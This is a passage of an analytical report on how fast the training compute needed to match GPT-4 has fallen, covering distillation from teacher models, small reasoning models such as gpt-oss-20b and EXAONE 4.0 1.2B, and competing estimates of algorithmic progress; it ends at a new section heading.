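| What the total includes | Qwen2.5-14B with R1 as teacher | Phi-4 with GPT-4o as teacher |
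|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 1.5e24 (7%) | 8.4e23 (4%) |
| Also writing the text | 1.5e24 (7%) | 1.1e24 (5%) |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 5.5e24 (26%) | 3.9e25 (186%) |
| Also a hundredth of the teacher's training | 1.6e24 (7%) | 1.5e24 (7%) |

Counting the teacher's full training compute, the Qwen model still took about a quarter of GPT-4's compute, while Phi-4 took nearly twice as much as GPT-4. If the teacher's compute is divided among a hundred student models, both totals fall to about 7% of GPT-4's. That division is realistic for Phi-4's teacher, GPT-4o, which OpenAI built to sell to the public and would have trained even without Phi-4.

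The full total for the Qwen model is still incomplete, because Qwen2.5's training data included text from Qwen2-72B. Adding the 3.0e24 FLOP used to train Qwen2-72B brings the total to 8.5e24, or 40% of GPT-4's. This count has no natural stopping point, since most recent training data contains some text from earlier models.

Regulators face the same problem when they set legal thresholds in FLOP. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting all the compute a project uses except what went into open resources that already existed. Under that rule, R1 would add nothing to a later project's total because anyone can download it, while a private teacher that a company trained for the project would count in full.

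### How much compute a teacher saves

An early demonstration used BERT, a text-analysis model Google released in 2018. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, made a version that was 40% smaller and 60% faster and kept 97% of BERT's language understanding. Epoch AI has reported that DistilBERT took only 3% of BERT's training compute. That figure should be treated with caution, because the paper's abstract doesn't give it and DistilBERT, with 60% of BERT's parameters, could have reached 3% only by processing about a twentieth as many tokens.

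The R1 students are more relevant to GPT-4. Epoch AI lists their scores at four sizes. The compute figures below use the 6ND rule, with 18 trillion training tokens for each Qwen2.5 base model, and exclude the teacher's compute.

| Model | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4 | – | 2.1e25 | – | 52.9% | 35.7% or 39% |
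| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 4e24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 3.5e24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 1.5e24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 7.6e23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 1.6e23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Alibaba's ordinary assistant version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 75.6% on MATH and 42.9% on GPQA in Microsoft's tests. Training the same base model on R1's output brought it to 93.9% and 59.1%, though it also made the answers much longer. For someone who already has both models, this training takes only roughly 0.02% more compute.

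The compute saved by distillation depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by several times on GPQA and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH. Because the gap is so wide, it cautions against generalising from either test. The 1.5B student, for example, beats GPT-4 by 31 points on MATH but falls slightly short of it on GPQA.

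Broader sets of tests suggest a smaller reduction in compute. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which for models of equal size means a sixth of the compute. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

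OpenAI also distilled its "mini" models from larger ones. Judging by their speed, the mini models may have several times fewer parameters than the larger ones, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Like Phi-4, the mini models do noticeably worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI concludes that training on a teacher's output probably reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, though it doubts the reduction reaches tenfold. It thinks the reduction is probably far larger if a developer wants only narrow abilities. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. It also expects developers to still need their own reinforcement learning, because copying a teacher's answers is unlikely to produce good reasoning in every kind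 of task.

### Whether distilled models belong in the trend

Anyone measuring how fast the compute requirement falls has to decide whether to include models trained on the output of larger ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) leaves them out of its main analysis because it studies how a model's capability depends on the compute in its final training run, and a distilled model also benefits from compute used elsewhere. If a company trains a large model and then distils it into one that needs a fifth of the compute for nearly the same scores, the requirement falls fivefold even though nobody has found a better way to train a model from scratch.

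Epoch AI gives a related reason for treating distillation separately. A better training method lets the developer of the most advanced model build a more capable one with the same compute, while distillation mostly reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities. Phi-4 did score higher than GPT-4o on two tests, so distillation can sometimes do more than reproduce existing abilities.

It is hard to tell which models to exclude. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers often don't disclose distillation and that even a frontier model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from a larger one. Many recent models have also trained on synthetic text, and there is no obvious threshold for excluding them. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis with distilled models included, the compute required fell by a factor of about 5 a year instead of 6, a difference far smaller than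 the uncertainty in either figure. However, this is a weak test of how much distillation matters, because the calculation follows the most capable models at each date, and small distilled models are seldom among them.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, calls it unprincipled to exclude models trained on the output of larger ones from a study of catch-up, because developers who follow the leaders will normally use existing models to write training text, supply probabilities to train on and even help with the research. Scher allows for exceptions, since a company can restrict access to its models, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude.

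For matching GPT-4, Scher has the better argument. The compute requirement includes every model that reaches a given score, even if it learned from a stronger model. Teachers well above GPT-4's level, such as R1 and Llama 3.1 405B, are already open-weight, and their developers can't take back downloaded copies. Access to stronger teachers is less certain, particularly if the leading companies stop releasing new models. Ho and colleagues' exclusion makes more sense for measuring frontier progress, where there is no stronger model to learn from. For a developer with no access to anyone else's models, the requirement would be closer to the 5.5e24 FLOP used to train R1 and its 14B student together than to the 1.5e24 FLOP for the student alone.

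## Very small reasoning models that outscore GPT-4

The smallest of the models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers beat GPT-4 on MATH with less than a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. It had learned to write out long reasoning before answering. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and the Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, two small models that also reason at length before answering. They outscored the original GPT-4 in science and mathematics with roughly 1/80 and 1/240 of its training compute, respectively. Both are weaker on factual knowledge and use far more compute per answer than you would expect from their size.

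### How reasoning training works

A developer first pre-trains the model on text in the usual way and fine-tunes it on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning comes next. LG AI Research's *EXAONE 4.0* (2025) describes LG's version:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its own working.
2. A program checks the final answers. It checks mathematical results by fixed rules and runs computer code against a set of tests.
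3. LG compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to that problem.
4. Training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Suppose one of four answers is right and earns a reward of 1, while the other three earn 0. The right answer gets 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong one gets 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33. LG then rescales these values across the batch of problems. Beforehand, LG had the model try each problem eight times and dropped those it solved every time.

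The reward depends on the final answer, so nobody has to grade the working. If the model is right more often when it double-checks a step or tries a second approach, training makes it do so more often, and its working tends to get longer.

Training a model to reason usually adds little to its total training compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the reasoning models it examined took less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. However, each time someone asks a question, generating the long reasoning takes about two operations per active parameter for every token.

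LG measured how much its small model depends on the extra tokens by capping their number. When the model hit the cap, LG inserted a sentence telling it to answer from the reasoning it had written so far.

| Tokens allowed for reasoning | 64,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 1.2B on AIME 2025 | 45.2% | 45.3% | 37.1% | 24.6% | 23.2% | 22.3% |

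The same model scores 23.5% with its reasoning mode switched off, so a cap of 8,000 tokens removes almost all the benefit of reasoning on these problems.

### gpt-oss-20b: about 1/80 of GPT-4's compute

gpt-oss-20b is an open-weight mixture of experts from August 2025, with 3.6 billion active parameters out of 20.9 billion. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts its training data only at "trillions of tokens", which is too vague for the 6ND rule. But OpenAI does give chip time. The larger gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips and the 20b model "almost 10x fewer", so perhaps 220,000. When DeepSeek trained V3, also a mixture of experts, its chips averaged about 3.4e14 operations a second. At that speed, gpt-oss-20b took

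220,000 × 3,600 × 3.4e14 ≈ 2.7e23 FLOP,

or 1/78 of the estimate for GPT-4. Speeds between 2e14 and 4e14 would give 1.6e23 to 3.2e23. The central figure implies about 12 trillion training tokens, which fits OpenAI's description. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-120b took about 2.6e24 FLOP, an eighth of GPT-4's total.

Users can set both models to low, medium or high reasoning effort.

| Test | Original GPT-4 | 20b, low | 20b, medium | 20b, high | 120b, high |
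|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4% | 80.4% | 84.0% | 85.3% | 90.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 35.7% or 39% | 56.8% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| AIME 2024 | – | 42.1% | 80.0% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| AIME 2025 | – | 37.1% | 72.1% | 91.7% | 92.5% |

On GPQA, gpt-oss-20b beats GPT-4 by a wide margin even at low reasoning effort. The gap is wider still in competition mathematics. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* lists a score of 1% for GPT-4 on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems in the style of the AIME. On MMLU, gpt-oss-20b's best score is a point below GPT-4's, even though it writes out its reasoning and GPT-4 did not. The larger gpt-oss-120b beats GPT-4 on MMLU as well.

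Epoch AI estimated how fast training methods have improved by comparing gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The two models took about the same training compute, but GPT-3 scored much lower on MMLU. Epoch used the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models to work out how MMLU scores rise with pre-training compute, and therefore how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach the same score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, on average, between the two models.

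Over five years, the rates in that range compound to a total saving of between 32 and about 3,000 times. The gain attributed to training in this comparison also comes partly from longer answers, since gpt-oss-20b's MMLU score drops to 80.4% at low reasoning effort.

### EXAONE 4.0 1.2B: 1/240 of GPT-4's compute

LG released EXAONE 4.0 1.2B in July 2025. It is a dense model, and LG trained it on 12 trillion tokens, about 10,000 for each parameter:

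6 × 1.2e9 × 12e12 = 8.6e22 FLOP

LG gives almost the same figure, 8.65e22, for pre-training. That is 0.4% of the estimate for GPT-4.

In the data behind Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the model scores above 25 on the late-2025 Artificial Analysis index, compared with 21.5 for GPT-4. LG's own results are much more uneven. In the table, BFCL tests whether a model can call software tools correctly.

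| Test | Original GPT-4 | EXAONE 1.2B, direct | EXAONE 1.2B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 35.7% or 39% | 40.1% | 52.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 1% (mock AIME) | 23.5% | 45.2% |
| MMLU-Redux | 86.4% (ordinary MMLU) | 66.9% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | – | 26.4% | 44.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | – | 74.7% | 67.8% |
| BFCL | – | 55.7% | 52.9% |

EXAONE scores clearly higher in mathematics and science but about 15 points lower on general knowledge. Reasoning made it slightly worse at calling tools and noticeably worse at following instructions.

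Opper, a company that resells access to models, lists ten test scores on its page *Exaone 4.0 1.2B*. They look like the components of the late-2025 index and appear to be for direct answers. EXAONE scored 0% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of command-line tasks, and 0% on reasoning over long documents, so GPT-4 can't have done worse on either. The ten scores average 20.3, just below GPT-4's 21.5.

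In LG's tests, reasoning raised EXAONE's scores on AIME, LiveCodeBench, GPQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) by a total of 59 points. Averaged over ten components, those gains would raise its index to about 26, which fits its place in Scher's data. If GPT-4 scores near 1% on AIME, that test alone accounts for 4.4 points of EXAONE's lead on the index, which is nearly all of it, and the two models are about level on the other nine tests combined.

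Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from 2026, did better on knowledge than EXAONE 1.2B. *DRVEXO-4B-Unified* (2026), which describes a speech and vision system built on Qwen3.5-4B, lists the base model's published MMLU-Pro score as 79.1%. EXAONE 1.2B reached 59.3% with reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B's score is close to the 81.2% that LG lists for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, whose original release had already passed GPT-4 on ordinary MMLU, so Qwen3.5-4B is probably at GPT-4 level on this kind of test.

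This model's exact training compute is uncertain without a token count. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, the total would be 8.6e23 FLOP, or 4% of GPT-4's. Matching GPT-4's compute would take 875 trillion tokens, so the model used far less than GPT-4 whatever the exact count, but there is no evidence that it needed less than gpt-oss-20b.

### How much pre-training does reasoning replace?

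Neither of these models isolates the effect of reasoning training, because their developers also changed the data and design. Epoch AI instead compared pairs of larger models in which one seems to be the reasoning version of the other. The main pair was GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to scores across OpenAI's models, then used it to estimate how much compute a non-reasoning model would need to match o1. On GPQA, it would need about 9 times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4o.

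Estimates for MATH, mock AIME problems and Anthropic's Claude models were also around 10, though individual figures for Claude ranged from 1 to 100. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives an example in which about $2 million of reasoning training on top of $20 million of pre-training could match a model with $200 million of pre-training. Epoch AI warns that the factor of 10 is rough and varies by test.

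Epoch also used the Claude models to separate the effect of training from that of longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, and Epoch assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. On that assumption, training and extended thinking contributed about equally, a factor of roughly 3 each for a total of 10. The training share still includes some effect of longer answers, because even without extended thinking Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

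Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch checked. They gained little at creative writing or on GeoBench, where a model guesses where someone took a photograph. OpenAI also reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing. Writing is harder to train for because a program can't easily grade it. Epoch suspects that weak handling of images limits the gains on GeoBench, and that developers have put less effort into such tasks than into mathematics. Neither explanation is complete, since reasoning models do well on AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers, and on VPCT, which also involves images.

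*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects to this kind of estimate and classes training on checkable answers among the changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". Epoch acknowledges part of the problem, which is that when the calculated factor is very large, there may not be enough text to train the equivalent non-reasoning model. The factor of 10 is best read as a measure of how far scores moved on particular tests, and should not be applied to GPT-4's abilities in general.

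### When long answers use up the saving

The total compute a model uses over its lifetime is

total = training + N × 2 × active parameters × tokens per answer,

where N is the number of answers. Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model that nearly matched GPT-4, makes a useful comparison with gpt-oss-20b. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B writes 500 tokens per answer, and gpt-oss-20b writes 20,000, about what OpenAI reports for AIME problems.

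| | Qwen2.5-72B, short answers | gpt-oss-20b, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 7.8e24 FLOP | 2.7e23 FLOP |
| One answer | 7.2e13 FLOP | 1.4e14 FLOP |
| Total after 1 billion answers | 7.9e24 FLOP | 4.1e23 FLOP |
| Total after 105 billion answers | 1.5e25 FLOP | 1.5e25 FLOP |

The small model uses twice as much compute per answer, and the totals meet at

N = (7.8e24 − 2.7e23) / (1.44e14 − 7.2e13) ≈ 105 billion answers.

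A service that gives 100 million such answers a day would reach that point in just under three years. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and took 3.3e24 FLOP to train, the totals would be equal sooner, after about 28 billion answers. The formula leaves out attention over long texts. Including it would make the totals equal after fewer answers in both cases.

Qwen2.5-72B has 20 times as many active parameters as gpt-oss-20b, so gpt-oss-20b must generate more than 20 times as many tokens before its answers take more compute. For everyday questions that need 2,000 tokens of reasoning, gpt-oss-20b uses less compute in both training and answering, so its total stays lower however many answers it gives.

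### What the higher scores measure

Reasoning helps a model use what it knows but adds few facts. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7% correctly and 91.4% incorrectly, so it almost never declined to answer. The 120b model got 16.8% right, and GPT-4o had scored 39.4 in Microsoft's tests. OpenAI attributes the weakness to the models' small size, as Microsoft did for Phi-4. EXAONE shows the same limit. Reasoning nearly doubled its AIME score but added less than 5 points on MMLU-Redux.

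The two companies also trained for the kinds of problem that benchmarks contain. LG drew its reinforcement learning problems from mathematics, code, science and instruction following, and curated its pre-training text for science and engineering. The effect is visible in a comparison with Qwen3-1.7B, which was trained with about four times as much compute. With reasoning on, the Qwen model scores 2 points higher than EXAONE on MMLU-Redux but 12 points lower on GPQA, a science benchmark. EXAONE's science score is therefore a poor measure of its knowledge in other fields.

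The model gpt-oss-20b can evidently solve new problems of a familiar kind, not just recall questions it has memorised. OpenAI lists its knowledge cutoff as June 2024, before the AIME 2025 competition took place, yet at high effort it did as well on the 2025 problems as on those from 2024. Epoch AI suspects that tuning models to benchmarks makes measured progress look somewhat faster than it is, but would adjust only slightly for this, because models carry some of the skill over to other tasks.

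The choice of tests also favours newer models. The late-2025 index includes tool use and benchmarks that did not exist in 2023. Scher concedes that hardly anyone trained models to use tools then, and that nobody could prepare for the later benchmarks, but still prefers current tests because they reflect what people now want from AI. That is reasonable for predicting what future models will cost to train, but it makes a higher index score weaker evidence that a model can replace GPT-4 in its original uses.

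The index has since changed again. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 replaced three tests that the best models had mastered with tests of economically useful work, difficult reasoning, and recalling facts without guessing. Artificial Analysis estimates GPT-4's score on version 4.3.2 at 7, while Opper lists an index score of 2.4 for EXAONE. If both figures come from similar versions, GPT-4 again outscores EXAONE. This evidence is weak because GPT-4's score is an estimate and EXAONE's seems to be for direct answers.

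### Does the cost per answer matter?

Scher measures reasoning models at their highest effort but does not count the compute they use to answer. The argument for this is that a single task costs little in absolute terms. In one study that Scher cites, language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Many criminals could pay that, so for misuse, whether a model can do the task matters more than the price. The arithmetic above supports leaving out this compute, since a million answers of 20,000 tokens from gpt-oss-20b take 1.4e20 FLOP, about 1/1,900 of its training compute.

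The defence is weaker for commercial work, because a business pays for every answer and compares that price with the value of the work or the price of another model. Training compute used to be a fair proxy for what an ability costs, but with reasoning models a developer can spend less on training while customers pay more to use the model, as with Qwen3's thinking mode. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required models that cost more to run.

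## How fast the compute requirement fell

Between March 2023 and April 2025, the training compute needed to match GPT-4 in mathematics, science and general knowledge fell by a factor of about 32, or roughly 5 per year. On the Artificial Analysis index, where small reasoning models do well, it fell by a factor of about 9 per year. Published estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of about 3 to about 60, and much of that spread is because researchers measured different things. Some tracked the lowest-compute model that reached a fixed score, while others averaged over hundreds of models or left out post-training.

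Catch-up progress is the factor by which the compute needed to match an existing score falls each year, whatever the cause. Frontier progress is the gain in the best available capability that comes from better methods rather than more compute. Several of the researchers below were mainly interested in frontier progress, so their figures do not always measure how fast the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell.

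### From GPT-4 to each later model

To turn a saving into a yearly rate, divide GPT-4's compute by the later model's and spread the ratio evenly over the months between them:

yearly factor = (GPT-4's compute ÷ later model's compute)^(12 ÷ months since March 2023)

DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used 6.4 times less compute, so its yearly factor is 6.4^(12/21) ≈ 2.9.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Times less than GPT-4 | Yearly factor | GPT-4 scores matched | Main shortfall |
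|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 7.2e23 | 29 | 13 | HumanEval | MMLU, by 18 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 6.3e24 | 3.3 | 2.5 | HumanEval, MATH, GPQA | MMLU, by 3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8e24 | 2.7 | 1.9 | MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA | HumanEval, within chance |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 8.4e23 | 25 | 6.3 | HumanEval, MATH, GPQA | MMLU, by 2 points |
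| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3e24 | 6.4 | 2.9 | MMLU, HumanEval, MATH, GPQA | HellaSwag |
| Mistral Small 3 | January 2025 | 1.15e24 | 18 | 4.9 | HumanEval, MATH | MMLU, by 5 points |
| R1's 1.5B student | January 2025 | 1.6e23 | 130 | 14 | MATH | GPQA, by 2 to 5 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | 6.5e23 | 32 | 5.3 | MATH, GPQA, probably MMLU | Knowledge, without reasoning |
| EXAONE 4.0 1.2B | July 2025 | 8.6e22 | 240 | 10.5 | GPQA, mock AIME, late-2025 index | Knowledge, by about 15 points |
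| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 2.7e23 | 78 | 6.1 | GPQA, mock AIME | MMLU, by 1 point |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 2.6e24 | 8 | 2.4 | MMLU, GPQA, mock AIME | – |

The models that match GPT-4 on the fewest benchmarks give the highest rates. R1's 1.5B student, which clearly beat GPT-4 only on MATH, implies a factor of 14, and Llama 3.1 8B implies a factor of 13 based on HumanEval alone. The four models that also match GPT-4 on MMLU, or probably do, imply factors between 1.9 and 5.3.

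The requirement falls only when a model matches GPT-4 with less compute than any earlier match. gpt-oss-120b matched GPT-4 with 2.6e24 FLOP, but this didn't lower the requirement because Qwen3-30B-A3B had probably done so four months earlier with a quarter of that compute. For a match that includes MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B set the new lows. The requirement fell 2.7-fold in the first 18 months and 12-fold in the next seven. The average rate was 5.3-fold a year over all 25 months, but about 70-fold a year when measured from Qwen2.5-72B.

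The yearly factor of 5.3 also depends on Epoch AI's rough estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The factor would be 3.8 if the true amount was half that estimate, and 7.4 if it was double.

### A line through the lowest-compute models

A rate calculated from two models is fragile, because one unusual model at either end changes it. Scher's analysis of December 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, uses more of them. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the late-2025 version of the Artificial Analysis index, in four steps:

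1. Choose a minimum score, such as 20.
2. Go through the models that reach it in order of release, and keep each one that used less compute than every model before it.
3. Plot the compute of the kept models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, and fit a straight line.
4. Convert the slope into a yearly factor. A fall of 1.21 powers of ten a year is a factor of 10^1.21 ≈ 16.

Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by confidence. Scher's main analysis uses those graded "confident" or "likely", and the last column of the table uses only those graded "confident".

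| Minimum index score | Start of the line | Models on the line | Yearly factor | Yearly factor, "confident" estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 | 7 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 10 | March 2023 | 3 | 70 | 1.2 |
| 15 | March 2023 | 6 | 11 | 33 |
| 20 | March 2023 | 8 | 8.6 | 40 |
| 25 | July 2024 | 7 | 210 | 266 |
| 30 | December 2024 | 5 | 17 | 10 |
| 35 | January 2025 | 5 | 26 | 19 |
| 40 | January 2025 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
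| 45 | February 2025 | 6 | 30,000 | 19,400 |
| 50 | August 2025 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 55 | August 2025 | 2 | 11 | 5.7 |
| 60 | August 2025 | 2 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Median | | | 16 | 13 |
| Weighted mean | | | 57 | 47 |

The 60 in Scher's title is the weighted mean of 57, rounded up. Scher chose the weights by judgement and gave none to the lines for scores of 50 and above, which are each based on only two models. The calculation averages the slopes and then converts the result into a factor, so one very steep line has a large effect. Removing the line for scores of 45 and above lowers the weighted mean to about 25. Also removing the line for scores of 25 and above lowers it to 17, nearly the same as the median.

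GPT-4 scores 21.5 on this index, so the relevant line is the one for scores of 20 and above. It runs from GPT-4 to EXAONE 4.0 1.2B and shows the compute requirement falling by a factor of 8.6 a year, slightly less than the factor of 10.5 calculated from those two models alone. The lines for 5, 10 and 15 also start with GPT-4, but only because the data lack weaker models from before 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scores 8.3 but has no compute estimate.

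With only "confident" compute estimates, the same score gives a factor of 40. GPT-4's estimate does not qualify, so the line starts on 23 July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, and still ends in July 2025. This leaves out the 16 months in which the requirement fell slowly, so the result is a worse answer about GPT-4 even though the compute data are better.

### Outliers and missing models

In the discussion under Scher's post, one reader argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were driving the results. In the reader's view, Meta and xAI had made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, so later developers could match those models cheaply without having learned much that was new. The reader also thought a method that produced yearly factors from 1.2 to more than a quadrillion could not be reliable. (The quadrillions appear when the data include Grok 4 and other models with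 poor compute estimates.)

Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44. The reader accepted that the original claim was wrong, but preferred the median because dropping what amounted to a single data point had still moved the mean a good deal. By the end, Scher's and the reader's views were fairly close. The reader thought factors of 16 to 26 were reasonable or slightly high for benchmark scores, and agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up.

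A more systematic check is to leave out one record-setting model at a time and redraw the line. For scores of 20 and above, the yearly factor then stays between 8 and 33. The high end probably comes from leaving out GPT-4, since that line would start later. Other lines are far less stable. The line for scores of 10 and above rests on three models, and its factor ranges from 1.2 to about 10 million.

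The method is also biased toward underestimates of compute, as Scher acknowledges. It uses the lowest compute figure at each point, so a model with an underestimated figure can set the line, while an overestimate usually has no effect. An early version of the analysis found a fall of about 200 times a year because the entries for a few models were wrong. Missing data can also mislead. Grok 3 is the first model on the line for scores of 45 and above, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. Training methods did not improve tenfold in that week. OpenAI's o1 had probably reached the level earlier with less compute than Grok 3, but the data have no reliable compute estimate for it.

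Scher supports the estimate of a 60-fold annual fall in training compute by comparing Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that rate, the reduction between the two models should have taken 7.1 months, and Alibaba achieved it in about 7.5. The comparison is weak support because Qwen2.5-72B is a dense model that needed more compute than Llama 3.1 70B, and most of the reduction came from switching to a mixture of experts.

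Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in an appendix to their 2025 paper, using Epoch AI's capability scores. They grouped models into narrow bands of capability and fitted a line to the compute records in each band. The compute requirement fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 per year, depending on the band, with a median of about 10. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the paper's scale. The factor is 10 for the band from 1.4 to 1.7, close to Scher's 8.6, but it is 300 for the overlapping band from 1.3 to 1.6, so the agreement with Scher is weak evidence.

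Ho and colleagues considered these results too unreliable for the main text. They point out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that pace held for a year, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Scher replies that their preferred method also relies on little data, because a crucial constant comes from 12 Llama models.

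### Fitting one equation to all models

The preferred method is to fit a statistical model, which means writing an equation that links compute, release date and performance, then finding the constants that best fit the data. This uses data from every language model, including those that set no record, but the answer depends on whether the equation is right.

The best-known estimate of this kind is that of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They began with the formula that DeepMind's researchers had fitted in their work on Chinchilla. It relates a model's error in predicting text, L, to its parameters N and training tokens D:

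L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model and its training data become. The other constants determine how quickly the rest of the error shrinks. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods work like extra parameters and extra text, both growing exponentially:

effective N = N × e^(n × years)

effective D = D × e^(d × years)

The fit estimates n and d, the rates of improvement. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens (N × D), so the two rates add. If the parameters and tokens needed for a given error each halve every 16 months, the compute halves every 8 months.

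Ho and colleagues fitted versions of this equation to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They compared around 90 versions by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In the version they chose, the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. The 95% interval was about 5 to 14 months, or factors between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. In the paper they published at the NeurIPS conference, they gave a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or factors between 1.5 and 64 a year.

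The estimate covers only pre-training. It is based on how well models predict text, which fine-tuning and reasoning training do not aim to improve, and its data end in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. It therefore describes the progress that led up to GPT-4 better than the progress since.

The equation also treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, the fit attributes some of the benefit of their methods to compute. A year of better methods then seems to replace less compute than it does, and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate comes out too high if the most skilled developers use less compute than others. Anson Ho, first author of the paper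 that used the equation, called the criticism potentially devastating in Epoch AI's newsletter and accepted that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper had found.

Ho and colleagues partly avoided the problem in 2025 by splitting the calculation in two. They wrote a model's capability C as

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is its training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of its methods and data. They first estimated k within families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, so that b stayed the same. With k fixed, they calculated b for every model and measured how fast it rose among the most capable ones.

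On average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. Better methods added 0.297 a year. Replacing that gain with compute would take a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

Small changes in k make a large difference, as the results for each source of k show.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
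| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 7 to 50 |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |

In the last row, which mixes developers and dates, the yearly factor drops to 2.7. Whitfill's argument implies such a drop if better methods go together with more compute. But when Ho and colleagues fitted capability to compute and release date in a single regression, they got a factor of 20 a year, with an interval of 7 to 40, so the question remains open.

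Ho and colleagues could not explain the high figure for Llama 3.1, because as far as they knew its smaller models were not distilled. But Meta used the 405B model to write some of their fine-tuning data. That would bring the small models closer to the large one, lower k and raise the estimate, though nobody has shown that the effect is big enough to explain the high figure.

Better results on familiar benchmarks could inflate all these figures. To test for this, Ho and colleagues compared capability scores from benchmarks that developers report with scores from benchmarks they don't. The scores from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 higher, which corresponds to about a factor of 2 in compute in total. The difference could be due to chance.

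According to Epoch AI, a separate statistical model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker puts the decline at a factor of 3 per year, with a range of 2 to 40.

### Shared progress and the smallest models

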